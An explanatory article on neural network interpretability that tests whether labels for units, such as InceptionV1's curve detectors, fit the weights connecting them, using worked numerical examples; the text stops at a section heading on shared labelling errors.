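# Checking what a neural network unit is said to detect against the weights that connect it to its neighbors

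## Units, feature visualizations and connecting weights

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a dog breed, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer consists of units, which many authors call neurons, and each unit computes a number from the numbers in the layer before it. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are mostly right. No programmer decides what the numbers stand for, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the units between input and output respond to. Their field is called interpretability.

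Researchers usually describe what a single unit detects with a label of a few words, such as "curve" or "dog head". A label can be wrong, and the error is hard to notice because there is no known correct label to compare it with. Circuits research, which studies units together with the connections between them, offers a possible check, since the labels of two connected units should be consistent with the weights between them.

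### What a unit computes

Write a_j for the activation of unit j, and a_i for the activations of the units in the previous layer. Then

a_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j)

Unit j multiplies each earlier activation a_i by w_ij, the weight of the connection from unit i. It then adds up the products and a constant b_j, the bias, to get the pre-activation. If the pre-activation is negative, the unit replaces it with zero, a step called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The result is the unit's activation, and researchers say the unit fires when its activation is above zero.

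Suppose three earlier units have activations 4, 1 and 6, their weights to unit j are 2, −3 and 0.01, and the bias is −1. The pre-activation is 8 − 3 + 0.06 − 1 = 4.06, so unit j fires. If the second activation rises from 1 to 3, the pre-activation drops to −1.94, which ReLU turns into zero. The third unit has the highest activation but makes almost no difference because its weight is so small.

ReLU keeps every activation at zero or above, so the product of an activation and a weight takes its sign from the weight. In *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced circuits research, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) accordingly interpret a positive weight as the earlier unit exciting the later one, and a negative weight as the earlier unit inhibiting it. A weight near zero means that the earlier unit has little direct effect. The size of a weight needs more careful interpretation than its sign,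 because the input to the later unit on a given image also depends on the earlier unit's activation. A large weight from a unit that rarely fires may matter less in practice than a modest weight from a unit that fires often and strongly.

Most networks for images are convolutional. A unit in a convolutional layer, also called a channel, computes a map of numbers, one for each position on a coarse grid laid over the image, and uses the same weights at every position. Each number is computed from a small window of the previous layer, often 3×3 or 5×5 positions, and each position in the window has its own weight. The connection between two units is therefore a small grid of weights.

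*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights between two convolutional layers as an array with four indices: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. For any fixed pair of channels, the weights form a two-dimensional grid that can be shown as an image. A positive weight in the upper left corner means that activity of the earlier unit above and to the left of the center excites the later unit. The grid therefore shows how the effect depends on position, which a single number could not. Olah and colleagues give the example of units that respond to an animal's head joined to its neck, where the head excites the unit only if it is on the correct side. A label for such a unit has to fit that arrangement as well as the fact that heads excite it.

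### InceptionV1

Most of the early work on circuits concerns a network that the interpretability literature mostly calls InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They built it for the ImageNet challenge, in which programs train on about 1.2 million images and then sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They won the 2014 classification contest by averaging the predictions of seven versions of the network, and the right category was missing from the top five guesses on 6.67% of the test images. The network has 22 layers with weights, and every convolution in it ends in ReLU, so the formula above describes its units.

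InceptionV1 is small and old by present standards, and its small size was part of its appeal. According to Distill, the online journal that published the early circuits articles, it has around 10,000 units, few enough for a group of people to study one at a time. Chris Olah, who led much of this work, said in a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that he and his collaborators understood about 3,000 of the units quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Researchers still use the network as a test case, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies a newer technique to the same early layers.

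Its layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a, or 3a, 3b and 4a for short, and a unit's name joins the layer to a number. For instance, researchers have labeled unit 3b:379 a curve detector. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that this unit's average pre-activation across the dataset is about −200 and that it fires in just 11% of cases. The unit is inactive by default and needs a good deal of excitation to fire.

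Circuits researchers often show weights for InceptionV1 that they have calculated from the raw ones. A 5×5 convolution over hundreds of channels takes a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues placed a narrower layer in front of it. In the 5×5 branch of layer 3b, this layer reduces the 256 channels of 3a to 32. Circuits researchers usually multiply its weights by those of the 5×5 convolution and treat the product, which they call expanded weights, as a direct connection from 3a to 3b. This ignores the ReLU between the two layers, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge.

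Multiplying weights through an intermediate layer to get "expanded weights" can also hide a real influence. Voss and colleagues describe units that respond to the boundaries of objects, partly through earlier units that fire when fine texture lies on one side and coarse texture on the other. A boundary unit responds whichever side each texture is on. Fine texture excites it in some contexts and inhibits it in others, but these contributions cancel in the expanded weights, so fine texture appears to have no effect. A near-zero expanded weight is therefore weaker evidence of no connection than a near-zero raw weight.

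The number of weights also makes them hard to check. One unit in the 5×5 branch of 3b has 256 incoming grids of 25 expanded weights each, or 6,400 weights in total. Researchers look at the largest weights and leave the many small ones unread. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much the small ones matter.

### Where a label comes from

A label normally rests on two kinds of evidence, an artificial image and a set of natural ones.

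A feature visualization is an artificial image made to activate a chosen unit strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and compute, for every pixel, whether a small change would raise or lower the unit's activation. They shift all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this procedure produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Researchers may therefore penalize sharp differences between neighboring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps so that only robust patterns remain. These constraints make the image legible, but they come from the researcher, not the network, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-made rules may introduce biases.

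Dataset examples are simpler to obtain. A researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation on each, and looks at the photographs that activate it most.

Feature visualizations are useful because they separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In his talk, Olah discusses unit 4b:409, whose dataset examples show dogs' heads. The unit might respond to whole heads, or only to snouts or a kind of fur that grows on heads. Researchers can't tell which from the photographs, because real dogs' heads have both snouts and fur. The visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their proper arrangement, which favors the whole-head interpretation. The same problem arises with unit 3b:379. Cammarata and colleagues note that many of the photographs that activate it most strongly are of clocks, so a researcher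 with only those photographs could mistake a curve detector for a clock detector.

Photographs can also be uninformative because they show too much. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of vision transformers, another type of image network, often respond to a few small patches of an image, sometimes to only one. A viewer who sees the whole photograph is unlikely to guess which patches those are, so the paper displays the patches alone.

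Feature visualization fails in a different way, because the optimization usually produces a single image at the extreme of what the unit responds to. The unit may behave differently on ordinary photographs that excite it moderately. It may also respond to a second kind of input that does not appear in the image because it excites the unit slightly less.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert visualized unit 143 in layer mixed4a and got an image of eyes and downward-curving edges, which a viewer could reasonably label "top of a dog's head". When they optimized for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward. All of them had the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly agreed with this, and included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit. Optimizing for variety can also mislead, because the pressure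 to make the images differ can add unrelated objects, including eyes.

Two experiments measured how much feature visualizations help people. In one, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*) showed participants images that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would also excite it. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing feature visualizations and 92% of the time after seeing natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. This comparison may favor photographs, because the new images were also photographs and the strength of feature visualization is supposed to be showing what causes a unit to respond.

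Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They covered a different patch in each of two copies of a photograph and asked people which copy excited the unit more. Someone who knows what causes the unit's response should be able to answer. Accuracy was 68% with feature visualizations, 66 to 67% with natural photographs and other alternatives, and 60% with no reference images. These averages over many units measure how well people predict responses, not how often a label is false. Still, an eight-point gain over no images is weak evidence for a label based only on a feature visualization.

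In practice, researchers use feature visualizations and photographs together. Olah and colleagues consider the combination quite strong evidence, because the visualization establishes something that activates the unit, and the photographs test whether the unit also reacts to something else.

### From labels to weights

A unit is upstream of units in later layers and downstream of units in earlier ones. Units joined by weights are neighbors. A circuit is a set of units and the weights that link them. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. For example, unit 4e:55 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

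Voss and colleagues compare reading a network's weights to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program, where the original variable names are gone and the analyst has to supply new ones. Feature visualizations serve as those names. In a typical circuit diagram, each unit appears as its visualization, with the grids of weights drawn between the pictures. A positive weight from unit 212 to unit 87 means little until the units are labeled "eye" and "dog head", which makes the weight look like part of a sensible procedure for recognizing dogs.

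Using a picture as a unit's name is convenient but can introduce errors. Olah's talk describes two steps, understanding the units correctly and then understanding the weights between them, so an error in the first step carries over into the second. The picture may mislead by accident, as it nearly did with the fur unit, or because somebody has altered the network so that the picture shows something else. But the weights do not depend on what the units are called, and every unit has many neighbors with labels of their own. Can a researcher use the weights around a unit to tell whether its picture is misleading?

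## Why the labels of connected units must fit the weights between them

A researcher who labels a unit "dog head" makes a claim about its weights as well as the pictures that excite it. If an earlier unit detects snouts, its weight to the dog-head unit should be positive, because a snout is evidence of a dog's head. If a later unit detects cars, the weight from the dog-head unit to it should be negative or close to zero. Anyone with a copy of the network can check both weights against the label.

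### From labels to predictions

The labels of two connected units together predict the sign of the weight between them, its rough size and, in a convolutional network, its position in the grid.

The weight between two units should be positive if the earlier unit detects part of what the later unit detects, or something that usually appears with it, and negative if the earlier unit detects evidence against it. The exact wording of a label can matter. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate units for dogs' heads facing left and facing right. The two groups inhibit each other through several layers, and then both excite a unit that responds to heads facing either way. So we should expect a negative weight from a unit that detects right-facing heads to one labeled "dog head facing left", but a positive weight to one labeled "dog head".

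A weight's size should be large where the earlier unit detects something important to the later one, and near zero where the two are unrelated. The positions of the weights should also fit the labels. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector in layer 4c that is excited by wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. If wheels excited the unit only at the top, the label "car" would be doubtful even though the weights had the right sign.

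Training fixed the weights before any researcher looked at the network, so no label can change them. A viewer, however, has to decide what a feature visualization shows. If the viewer labels the unit wrongly, a few predictions based on that label may still match the unit's weights by luck, but several should fail.

For incoming weights, this is close to a proof. A unit receives information about the image only through the previous layer, so it can fire on flowers only if units that are active on flowers push its pre-activation above zero. If all of those units have negative weights to it, and its bias is also negative, it cannot fire on an ordinary photograph of a flower, whatever its visualization looks like. In practice the proof has a gap, because researchers read only the largest weights and the many small ones could add up. A commenter on the essay by Olah and colleagues similarly worried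 that researchers would get very good at telling stories about 95% of the weights while missing something important in the other 5%.

Outgoing weights are weaker evidence for a label than incoming weights, because they show how later units use the unit, and that use may be one that nobody would guess from a correct label. A flower detector might well excite a bee detector, since bees and flowers often appear in the same photographs. Olah and colleagues treat how earlier units build a unit and how later units use it as separate arguments for its label.

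Circuits researchers have made most of this argument. In his 2020 talk, Olah said that "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons". He explained why in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Researchers often publish pictures of the weights in a network's first layer, where they know the inputs are the red, green and blue values of the image, but almost never of the weights in later layers, where they don't know what the inputs and outputs stand for.

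That reasoning goes from labels to weights, but the consistency check also requires reasoning from weights to labels. Olah comes closest to providing this in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). He points out that a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y are, yet x and y ultimately get their meaning from how the program uses them. It seems to follow that a name can misdescribe how a variable is used. If a reverse engineer names a variable "temperature" and then finds that the program adds it to a bank balance, the name is probably a mistake.

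Olah and colleagues also call circuits "very much falsifiable", because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The claim that a wrong label would show up in the weights is an inference from their arguments. Olah does not make it in the interview, and *Visualizing Weights* does not make it either.

### An invented example: a flower or a bird

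Suppose a unit sits just before the output of an image classifier, and its feature visualization looks like a flower. A researcher labels it "flower" and then looks at six of its weights. The unit and the numbers are invented.

| Connection | Weight | Sign that "flower" predicts | Sign that "bird" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| from "beak" | +0.9 | negative | positive |
| from "feather texture" | +0.8 | negative | positive |
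| from "petal" | −0.1 | positive | negative |
| from "stem" | −0.4 | positive | negative |
| to the class "finch" | +1.1 | negative | positive |
| to the class "daisy" | −0.6 | positive | negative |

The label "flower" gets all six signs wrong and "bird" gets all six right.

We can test these weights on two photographs, setting the bias to zero and ignoring all other inputs. In a photograph of a finch perched on a stem, let the beak unit have activation 3, the feather unit 4, the petal unit 0 and the stem unit 1. The pre-activation is 2.7 + 3.2 − 0 − 0.4 = 5.5, so the unit fires. It adds 5.5 × 1.1 = 6.05 to the "finch" score and subtracts 5.5 × 0.6 = 3.3 from the "daisy" score. In a photograph of a daisy, let the petal unit have activation 5, the stem unit 3 and the other two zero. The pre-activation is −0.5 − 1.2 = −1.7, which ReLU turns into zero, so the supposed flower detector does not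 respond to the daisy.

Some of the six weights are better evidence than others. The petal weight is so small that its sign hardly matters. It still counts against "flower", because petals should excite a flower detector strongly, but it is weak evidence for "bird", which would fit a weight of zero or +0.1 about as well. The stem weight is also doubtful evidence for "bird", because birds perch on stems and a researcher could reasonably have expected a slightly positive weight. The beak, feather and finch weights are the clearest evidence, since each is large and has the sign expected of a bird detector.

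The weights don't explain why the visualization looks like a flower. Perhaps the optimization produced feathers fanned out around a beak, and the viewer saw petals around a center. The dataset examples would probably answer the question, and the mismatch gives the researcher a reason to look at them again.

### How much a matching sign is worth

Suppose a false label matches the sign of any given weight half the time by chance. If six weights are independent tests, a false label passes all of them with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. Six matching signs would then be fairly good evidence for a label.

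But the six weights in the example are probably not independent. Beaks, feathers and finches appear in the same photographs, so a unit with a positive connection to one of them is likely to have positive connections to the other two. The same is true of petals, stems and daisies. The six weights may therefore provide only two independent facts, that the unit responds to birds and that it does not respond to flowers. A false label would then match both by chance 1 time in 4.

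Real networks can have far more repetition than this. Many curve detectors in InceptionV1 are rotated copies of one another, with rotated copies of the same weights. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah says that this symmetry made the curve circuits about 50 times simpler to understand, because a researcher who understands one copy understands them all. The same repetition weakens the consistency check. If 100 matching weights contain 50 times fewer independent facts, they count as only two, and the chance of passing by luck is again 1 in 4.

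The assumption that a false label matches half the time is also doubtful, because researchers do not choose labels at random. A wrong label is often nearly right, like "top of a dog's head" for a unit that responds to dog fur, and most neighbors that fit the wrong label also fit the correct one. If such a label matches the sign of each weight 90% of the time, it passes six independent tests with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The check is therefore much better at catching a bird detector labeled "flower" than a fur detector labeled "dog head".

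Correct labels will sometimes fail a test too, so we need to compare how often correct and false labels pass. Suppose a correct label predicts the signs of 90% of weights and a false one predicts 50%. A match is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the label is correct, and a mismatch is 0.5/0.1 = 5 times as likely if it is false. With these numbers, only three or more independent matches would outweigh one mismatch, so a researcher learns more from a failed prediction than from a successful one.

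A vague label is hard to refute because it predicts very little about the weights. Suppose the researcher had labeled the unit "something seen outdoors". Beaks, petals and stems all appear outdoors, and so do finches and daisies, so hardly any set of weights would count against the label. "Bird's head facing left" is much easier to refute because it predicts that the positive weights from the beak unit lie toward the left of the grid, which a researcher can check by looking at the grid. Making a label more precise before checking it takes little effort and gives a stronger test.

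### Which label is wrong?

Every prediction depends on two labels, so a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which label to change. The weight of +0.9 between "beak" and "flower" is a problem for "flower" only if the first unit detects beaks. It might instead detect the pointed tips of petals.

More connections help to narrow this down. To keep the label "flower", the researcher would have to decide that all four upstream labels are wrong or misleading, and would still have to explain the two class weights. Changing "flower" to "bird" accounts for all six weights. The researcher can check the neighbors' labels in the same way. If small curved and pointed shapes excite the beak unit, and the beak unit excites several other units with bird labels, then "beak" is probably correct. This reasoning assumes that errors in the neighbors' labels are independent, but labels produced by the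 same flawed method might be wrong together.

The two class weights are especially useful because the output units have known meanings, the categories "finch" and "daisy", which were assigned by the people who trained the network. The colors of the input pixels are just as certain. Labels in the middle layers have nothing this certain nearby to be checked against, so a mismatch there is harder to resolve.

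Alternatively, both labels may be correct and the weight uninformative. When a network stores more features than it has units, some weights between features arise only because the features share units. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, calls these interference weights and describes them as essentially noise. One strange weight is therefore much weaker evidence that a label is wrong than a pattern of strange weights. A neighbor may also be polysemantic, in which case a single label predicts only part of what its weights do.

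Such neighbors raise the question of whether single units are the right things to label. Olah's 2022 note gives a reason why they often are. ReLU and similar functions act on each unit separately, which encourages a network to align its features with units rather than with arbitrary combinations of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides recent support from language models. It compares single units with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. It reports that the units are just as sparse as those features, and uses the units to trace circuits. Single units are therefore reasonable candidates for labels in these models too, although a sparse set of units can still include some that are hard to describe.

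### Saving a label after the fact

A determined researcher can explain away almost any mismatch with plausible reasons thought up after seeing the weights. The researcher might say that the unit detects flowers that birds visit, which would explain the beak and feather weights. The positive weight to "finch" would fit because finches eat seeds from flower heads, and the negative weight to "daisy" would fit because daisies are too flimsy for a bird to perch on.

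In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah similarly warns that guesses about what is inside a network are often wrong, and that people tend to guess first and then look for evidence that they were right. His example is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. About 5% of its last layer turned out to concern geography, which he says he would never have predicted.

Researchers can also make a false label look correct by choosing which weights to show. A false label that matches half of all signs will match about ten weights out of twenty, and a diagram with only those ten would show perfect agreement. To prevent this, a researcher can decide in advance which weights to check, such as the ten largest in each direction, and write down the predicted signs before looking at them. Ideally, the person making the predictions has never seen the weights.

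A rescued label leads to new predictions, which can also fail. If the invented unit detects flowers that birds visit, it should not fire for a photograph of a finch on a bare branch. But with the beak unit at 3 and the feather unit at 4, the pre-activation is 5.9, and the unit fires strongly. Adding a flower to the photograph, with the petal unit at 5 and the stem unit at 3, lowers the pre-activation to 4.2, so the rescue fails.

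Another way to test a label is to change the network. In his talk, Olah asks "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" and answers in part that we can edit circuits and see what happens. When he and his collaborators removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. If the invented unit detects birds, removing it should cause more errors on photographs of finches and have little effect on photographs of daisies. If it detects flowers, the opposite should happen. Part of the result follows from the weights, since removing the unit must lower the finch score whenever the unit was active. The experiment also shows which photographs activate the unit.

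It is harder to build a circuit from scratch with an explanation that merely sounds right. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand and got units that behave much like InceptionV1's curve detectors. Looser predictions can also be convincing, and Olah says in the interview that he trusts an interpretation more when it leads to a concrete prediction about a system's behavior. For example, some units in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name, which suggests that writing could fool the network, and CLIP did classify an apple as an iPod when somebody stuck a note reading "iPod" on it.

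Even a label that passes all of these checks may poorly describe what a unit does on typical inputs, since a large weight can come from a unit that rarely fires. Suppose that the beak unit fires on 1% of photographs, with an activation of 5. Its average contribution to the bird unit is 0.9 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.045. Suppose also that a "blue sky" unit has a weight of only +0.05 but fires on 40% of photographs, again with an activation of 5. Its average contribution is 0.05 × 5 × 0.4 = 0.1, more than twice as much. On a photograph of a bird where both units fire, however, the beak unit contributes 4.5 and the sky unit only 0.25. A researcher could see from the weights that beaks are important, but would have to run ordinary photographs through the network to notice the sky unit's contribution.

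## The check carried out on curve detectors

The most thorough comparison of labels with weights in a real network covers ten units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1, which Olah and colleagues label curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Unit 3b:379, whose most strongly activating photographs include many clocks, is one of the ten. The label is fairly precise because it excludes units that detect larger shapes containing curves, such as circles or S-shapes, and units that respond to lines or sharp corners.

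They give seven arguments for it:

1. Feature visualization: an image optimized to excite the unit reliably shows curves.
2. Dataset examples: the photographs that excite it strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that excite it moderately contain flawed or slightly rotated ones.
3. Synthetic examples: it responds to drawn curves near its preferred angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
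4. Joint tuning: if a researcher gradually rotates a photograph that excites one unit, that unit stops firing and the next one in the family starts.
5. Implementation: the weights into the unit amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. Use: the later units that depend on it detect things that contain curves.
7. Handwritten circuit: a network whose weights people set by hand, following this explanation, detects curves in much the same way.

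Only the arguments from implementation, use and the handwritten circuit involve weights. Olah and colleagues point out that these arguments stay easy to apply when a label gets more complicated. For instance, testing a dog-head detector on synthetic images requires building a 3D model of a dog's head, but its weights are as easy to look up as a curve detector's.

### Making the weights readable

Researchers read a curve detector's connections to layer 3a as expanded weights, which skip the narrow 32-channel layer, or bottleneck, in between. At position p, bottleneck channel k has the activation

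h_k(p) = max(0, Σ_i u_ki a_i(p) + c_k)

where a_i is the activation of unit i in 3a, u_ki is a weight and c_k is a bias. The 5×5 convolution then gives curve detector j the pre-activation

z_j(p) = Σ_d Σ_k v_jk(d) h_k(p + d) + b_j

where d runs over the 25 positions in the window. If we ignore the max(0, ·) in the first formula, we can substitute it into the second. The weight from unit i to unit j at position d is then

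W_ji(d) = Σ_k v_jk(d) u_ki

Expanded weights skip the bottleneck. *Visualizing Weights* gives a good reason for this: the bottleneck squeezes so much information into so few channels that many of them are polysemantic and hard to label. Expanding can also reveal a pattern that is hard to see one layer at a time. Unit 3b:208 detects black-and-white centers, and its strongest inputs are several units that distinguish black and white from color. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs together detect an absence of color in the center.

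Ignoring the ReLU can change what a weight means. For example, if a bottleneck channel computes h = max(0, a₁ − a₂) and unit j gives it a weight of −1, the expanded weights are −1 from the first unit and +1 from the second, so the second unit seems to excite unit j. When the second unit has activation 3 and the first is silent, the contribution calculated from the expanded weights is +3, but the real contribution is zero because h is zero. When the first unit has activation 4 instead, the second unit raises the contribution from −4 to −1. The second unit can therefore reduce inhibition but can't make unit j fire by itself, and a researcher who had predicted excitation would wrongly count the +1 as a match.

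Voss and colleagues suggest catching cases like this by computing how much one unit affects another on a particular image, or the largest effect it could have on any image. Both calculations keep the ReLU, but they take more work than reading a table of expanded weights, so it makes sense to save them for the connections a label depends on.

The network also cannot set each expanded weight separately, because every unit in the 5×5 branch receives information from 3a through the same 32 bottleneck channels. Some small expanded weights may therefore be by-products of channels that mainly carry other information.

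*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) says that diagrams pairing these grids with feature visualizations give "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones. But a viewer who already sees a curve in both pictures may too readily accept the grid between them as evidence that the features combine that way.

### How earlier units build a curve detector

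The curve detectors in 3b get most of their input from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in 3a, which Olah and colleagues call early curve detectors. Where an early detector and a full one prefer similar orientations, the strong positive weights lie along the curve that the full detector responds to, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. An invented grid for a unit that detects an arch could look like this:

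| | Far left | Left | Center | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| **Upper** | +2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| **Middle** | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| **Lower** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the image contains an arch in the right place, and the early arch detector has activation 1 at all seven positions along it. This contributes 7 × 2 = 14 to the full detector. If the same arch sits two rows lower, its top falls on the three −1s in the middle row and its sides fall on zeros, so the contribution is −3. A flat edge along the top row might activate the early detector weakly, at 0.3 in each position, and contribute 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The full detector therefore responds much more strongly to a whole arch than to a flat edge or an arch in the wrong place.

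Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. We'd expect this sign, because a piece of a dip where the arch should be is evidence against an arch. The negative weights should also stop the unit from firing on a tangle of curves running in every direction, because the excitation and inhibition would largely cancel. When an early detector's orientation is similar but not identical to the unit's, Olah and colleagues often find stronger positive weights on the side of the curve where the two align better.

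If one curve detector prefers an orientation 90 degrees away from another's, its weight grids are roughly the other's turned by 90 degrees. The label "curve at this angle" therefore predicts which early detectors should excite the unit and where in the window. This is much more specific than predicting only the sign of a weight. There are 480,700 ways to choose seven cells out of 25, and very few of them form an arch of the right size at the right angle. A chance match is more likely than that number suggests, since nearby weights in a grid tend to be similar and a viewer would accept any roughly arch-shaped pattern. Even so, one grid like this is better evidence than several matching signs.

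Ten rotated copies of the same pattern add little support for the label that all ten units share, but they are more useful for finding a single wrong label in the family. If nine units' grids were rotated copies of one another and the tenth unit's grid was not, the tenth unit's label would be suspect even if its visualization looked like a good curve.

The grids also help settle whether 3b:379 detects clocks. A clock face is round, so a clock detector should be excited by early curve detectors of every orientation, arranged in a ring, and probably by units that respond to hands or numerals. The curve detectors instead have positive weights from early detectors of similar orientation, along a single arc, which fits a curve but not a clock.

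### How later units use it

The units in the next layer that use curve detectors detect circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions, as we'd expect. A circle contains curves of every orientation, so a circle detector should have positive weights from all the curve detectors, with the arch detector exciting it from the top of its window and the dip detector from the bottom. In a spiral the orientations follow the same order, but the curve moves away from the center as it turns, so the positive weights should also lie progressively farther from the center. Balls and jars have curved outlines, and stripes or shadows on them usually bend too, so a detector for rounded surfaces should be excited by several parallel curves.

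Olah and colleagues report that later units use the curve detectors "in the expected manner". It is not clear how many of these uses they predicted before looking. These uses are also weak evidence that the units detect curves rather than short straight edges, because a network could build a passable circle out of edges. The incoming grids and the drawn test images distinguish the two much better.

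### The handwritten network

*Curve Circuits* uses a handwritten network to test whether an explanation is complete enough to produce a working curve detector, since matching grids do not show that.

Olah calls this a clean-room reimplementation, a software term for rewriting a program from an understanding of how it works, without copying its code. He says it has hundreds of units across five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda estimates that the original circuit has roughly 50,000 parameters.

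Cammarata, Olah and their colleagues then showed both networks drawn curves of varying radius and orientation. The handwritten units respond approximately as the originals do across a range of radii and orientations. Changes in color and texture have little effect on the original units but affect the handwritten ones more.

To write the Python program, the researchers had to turn labels like "line" and "early curve" into numbers. If one of those labels had been badly wrong, the units built on it would probably not have responded to curves.

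However, the comparison uses drawings of curves, so it can only show how the two networks respond to curves. Suppose that 3b:379 also fired on a certain kind of fur. The handwritten unit would not, and the two would still agree on every drawing in the test.

Replacing the original units in InceptionV1 with the handwritten ones also tests whether the rest of the network can use their outputs on ordinary photographs. Nanda reports that the researchers did this and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure and warns that image models are outside his expertise. He also lists as an open problem how much performance handwritten curve detectors can recover, particularly if they include color.

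A figure for how well handwritten curve detectors replace the originals would be hard to interpret without knowing the network's accuracy with no curve detectors. Suppose the intact network is right on 70% of photographs, the network without curve detectors on 67%, and the network with handwritten ones on 69%. The handwritten detectors have recovered two thirds of the accuracy lost by removing the originals. Reporting only that the network kept about 99% of its original accuracy would make the replacement seem nearly perfect, although the network would keep about 96% with no curve detectors at all.

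Nanda suggests another test, causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed. A researcher replaces the network activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs. If the explanation is right, the network's behavior should hardly change. Unlike the handwritten network, this would test the parts of the curve circuit that the explanation leaves out. Nanda expects it to be difficult because precisely controlled images are much harder to make than precisely controlled text.

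### The small weights and a second cause

Olah and colleagues claim that curves make these units fire, that each unit prefers a different orientation, and that any other cause must be rare or must excite the unit more weakly. They say their seven arguments do not fully exclude a rare case in which a curve detector fires for something else. They see no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

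That is a reasonable standard for establishing that curve detectors exist. It is less reassuring when looking for misleading units, because a unit can mislead if it also responds to something its picture does not show.

Small weights could add up to such a cause. Each curve detector has 6,400 expanded weights. Suppose that 6,000 of them have a magnitude of 0.01, and that the earlier units they connect to all have activation 1. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.01 × √6,000, or 0.8, which is negligible next to the 14 that the arch contributed. But if some kind of image activates only 1,400 of these inputs, all with positive weights, their contributions also add up to 14. A researcher who read only the largest weights would not learn that such images excite the unit as much as a perfect arch does.

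The visualization would probably not reveal a second cause either, because it tends to show only the main one. The largest weights usually come from the main cause too, so a researcher who finds that they agree with the visualization may have confirmed that cause twice without learning anything about a second one.

Photographs that excite the unit only moderately are a better place to look for a second cause of its activation. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated 3b:379. When he and his colleagues accounted for how often each level of activation occurs and how strong it is, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's total activation. They attributed the other 45% to labeling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Labeling errors do explain some of it, since many of the images he had marked as unrelated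 turned out to contain faint curves. But 45% is large enough to include the effect of a weak second cause.

The account of the ten units also left out some curve features. The units' preferred orientations leave gaps, including two large ones. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders on the same layer and found curve features that fill several of these gaps. Each of these features is spread over a number of units, so a check that goes through the layer one unit at a time cannot find it. The labels of the ten units can still be correct, but some of the unexplained small weights may belong to features like these. By its own description, the paper is a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

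### Why this was not a blind test

The researchers picked a favorable case for this check. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, another article in the Distill series, describes curve detectors as a natural feature for a vision system and notes that scientists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. Curves are also easy to draw, and the detectors are only a few layers from the pixels.

The same article raises the worry that circuits research might work only for features as intuitive as this one. It responds with the example of fifteen units in mixed3a that detect fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which nobody had expected to find. The example is good evidence that researchers can understand a feature they would not have guessed, but it isn't evidence that they would notice a wrong label, because here too they were working out what the units detect, not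 looking for a false label planted among true ones.

A blind test would have to include some false labels. Someone could take 100 well-understood units, secretly change the labels of 20, and give the list to a researcher who can see the weights but not the visualizations or photographs. The test would measure how many of the 20 false labels the researcher catches and how many of the 80 correct ones the researcher rejects. Some of the false labels should be close to the truth, such as "circle" or "edge" for a curve detector, because a label like "dog head" would be too easy to rule out from the weights.

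## Errors that all the labels share

The check can expose a label that is inconsistent with the labels of neighboring units. But if all the labels are wrong in the same way, they may still be consistent with one another.

### Swapping left and right

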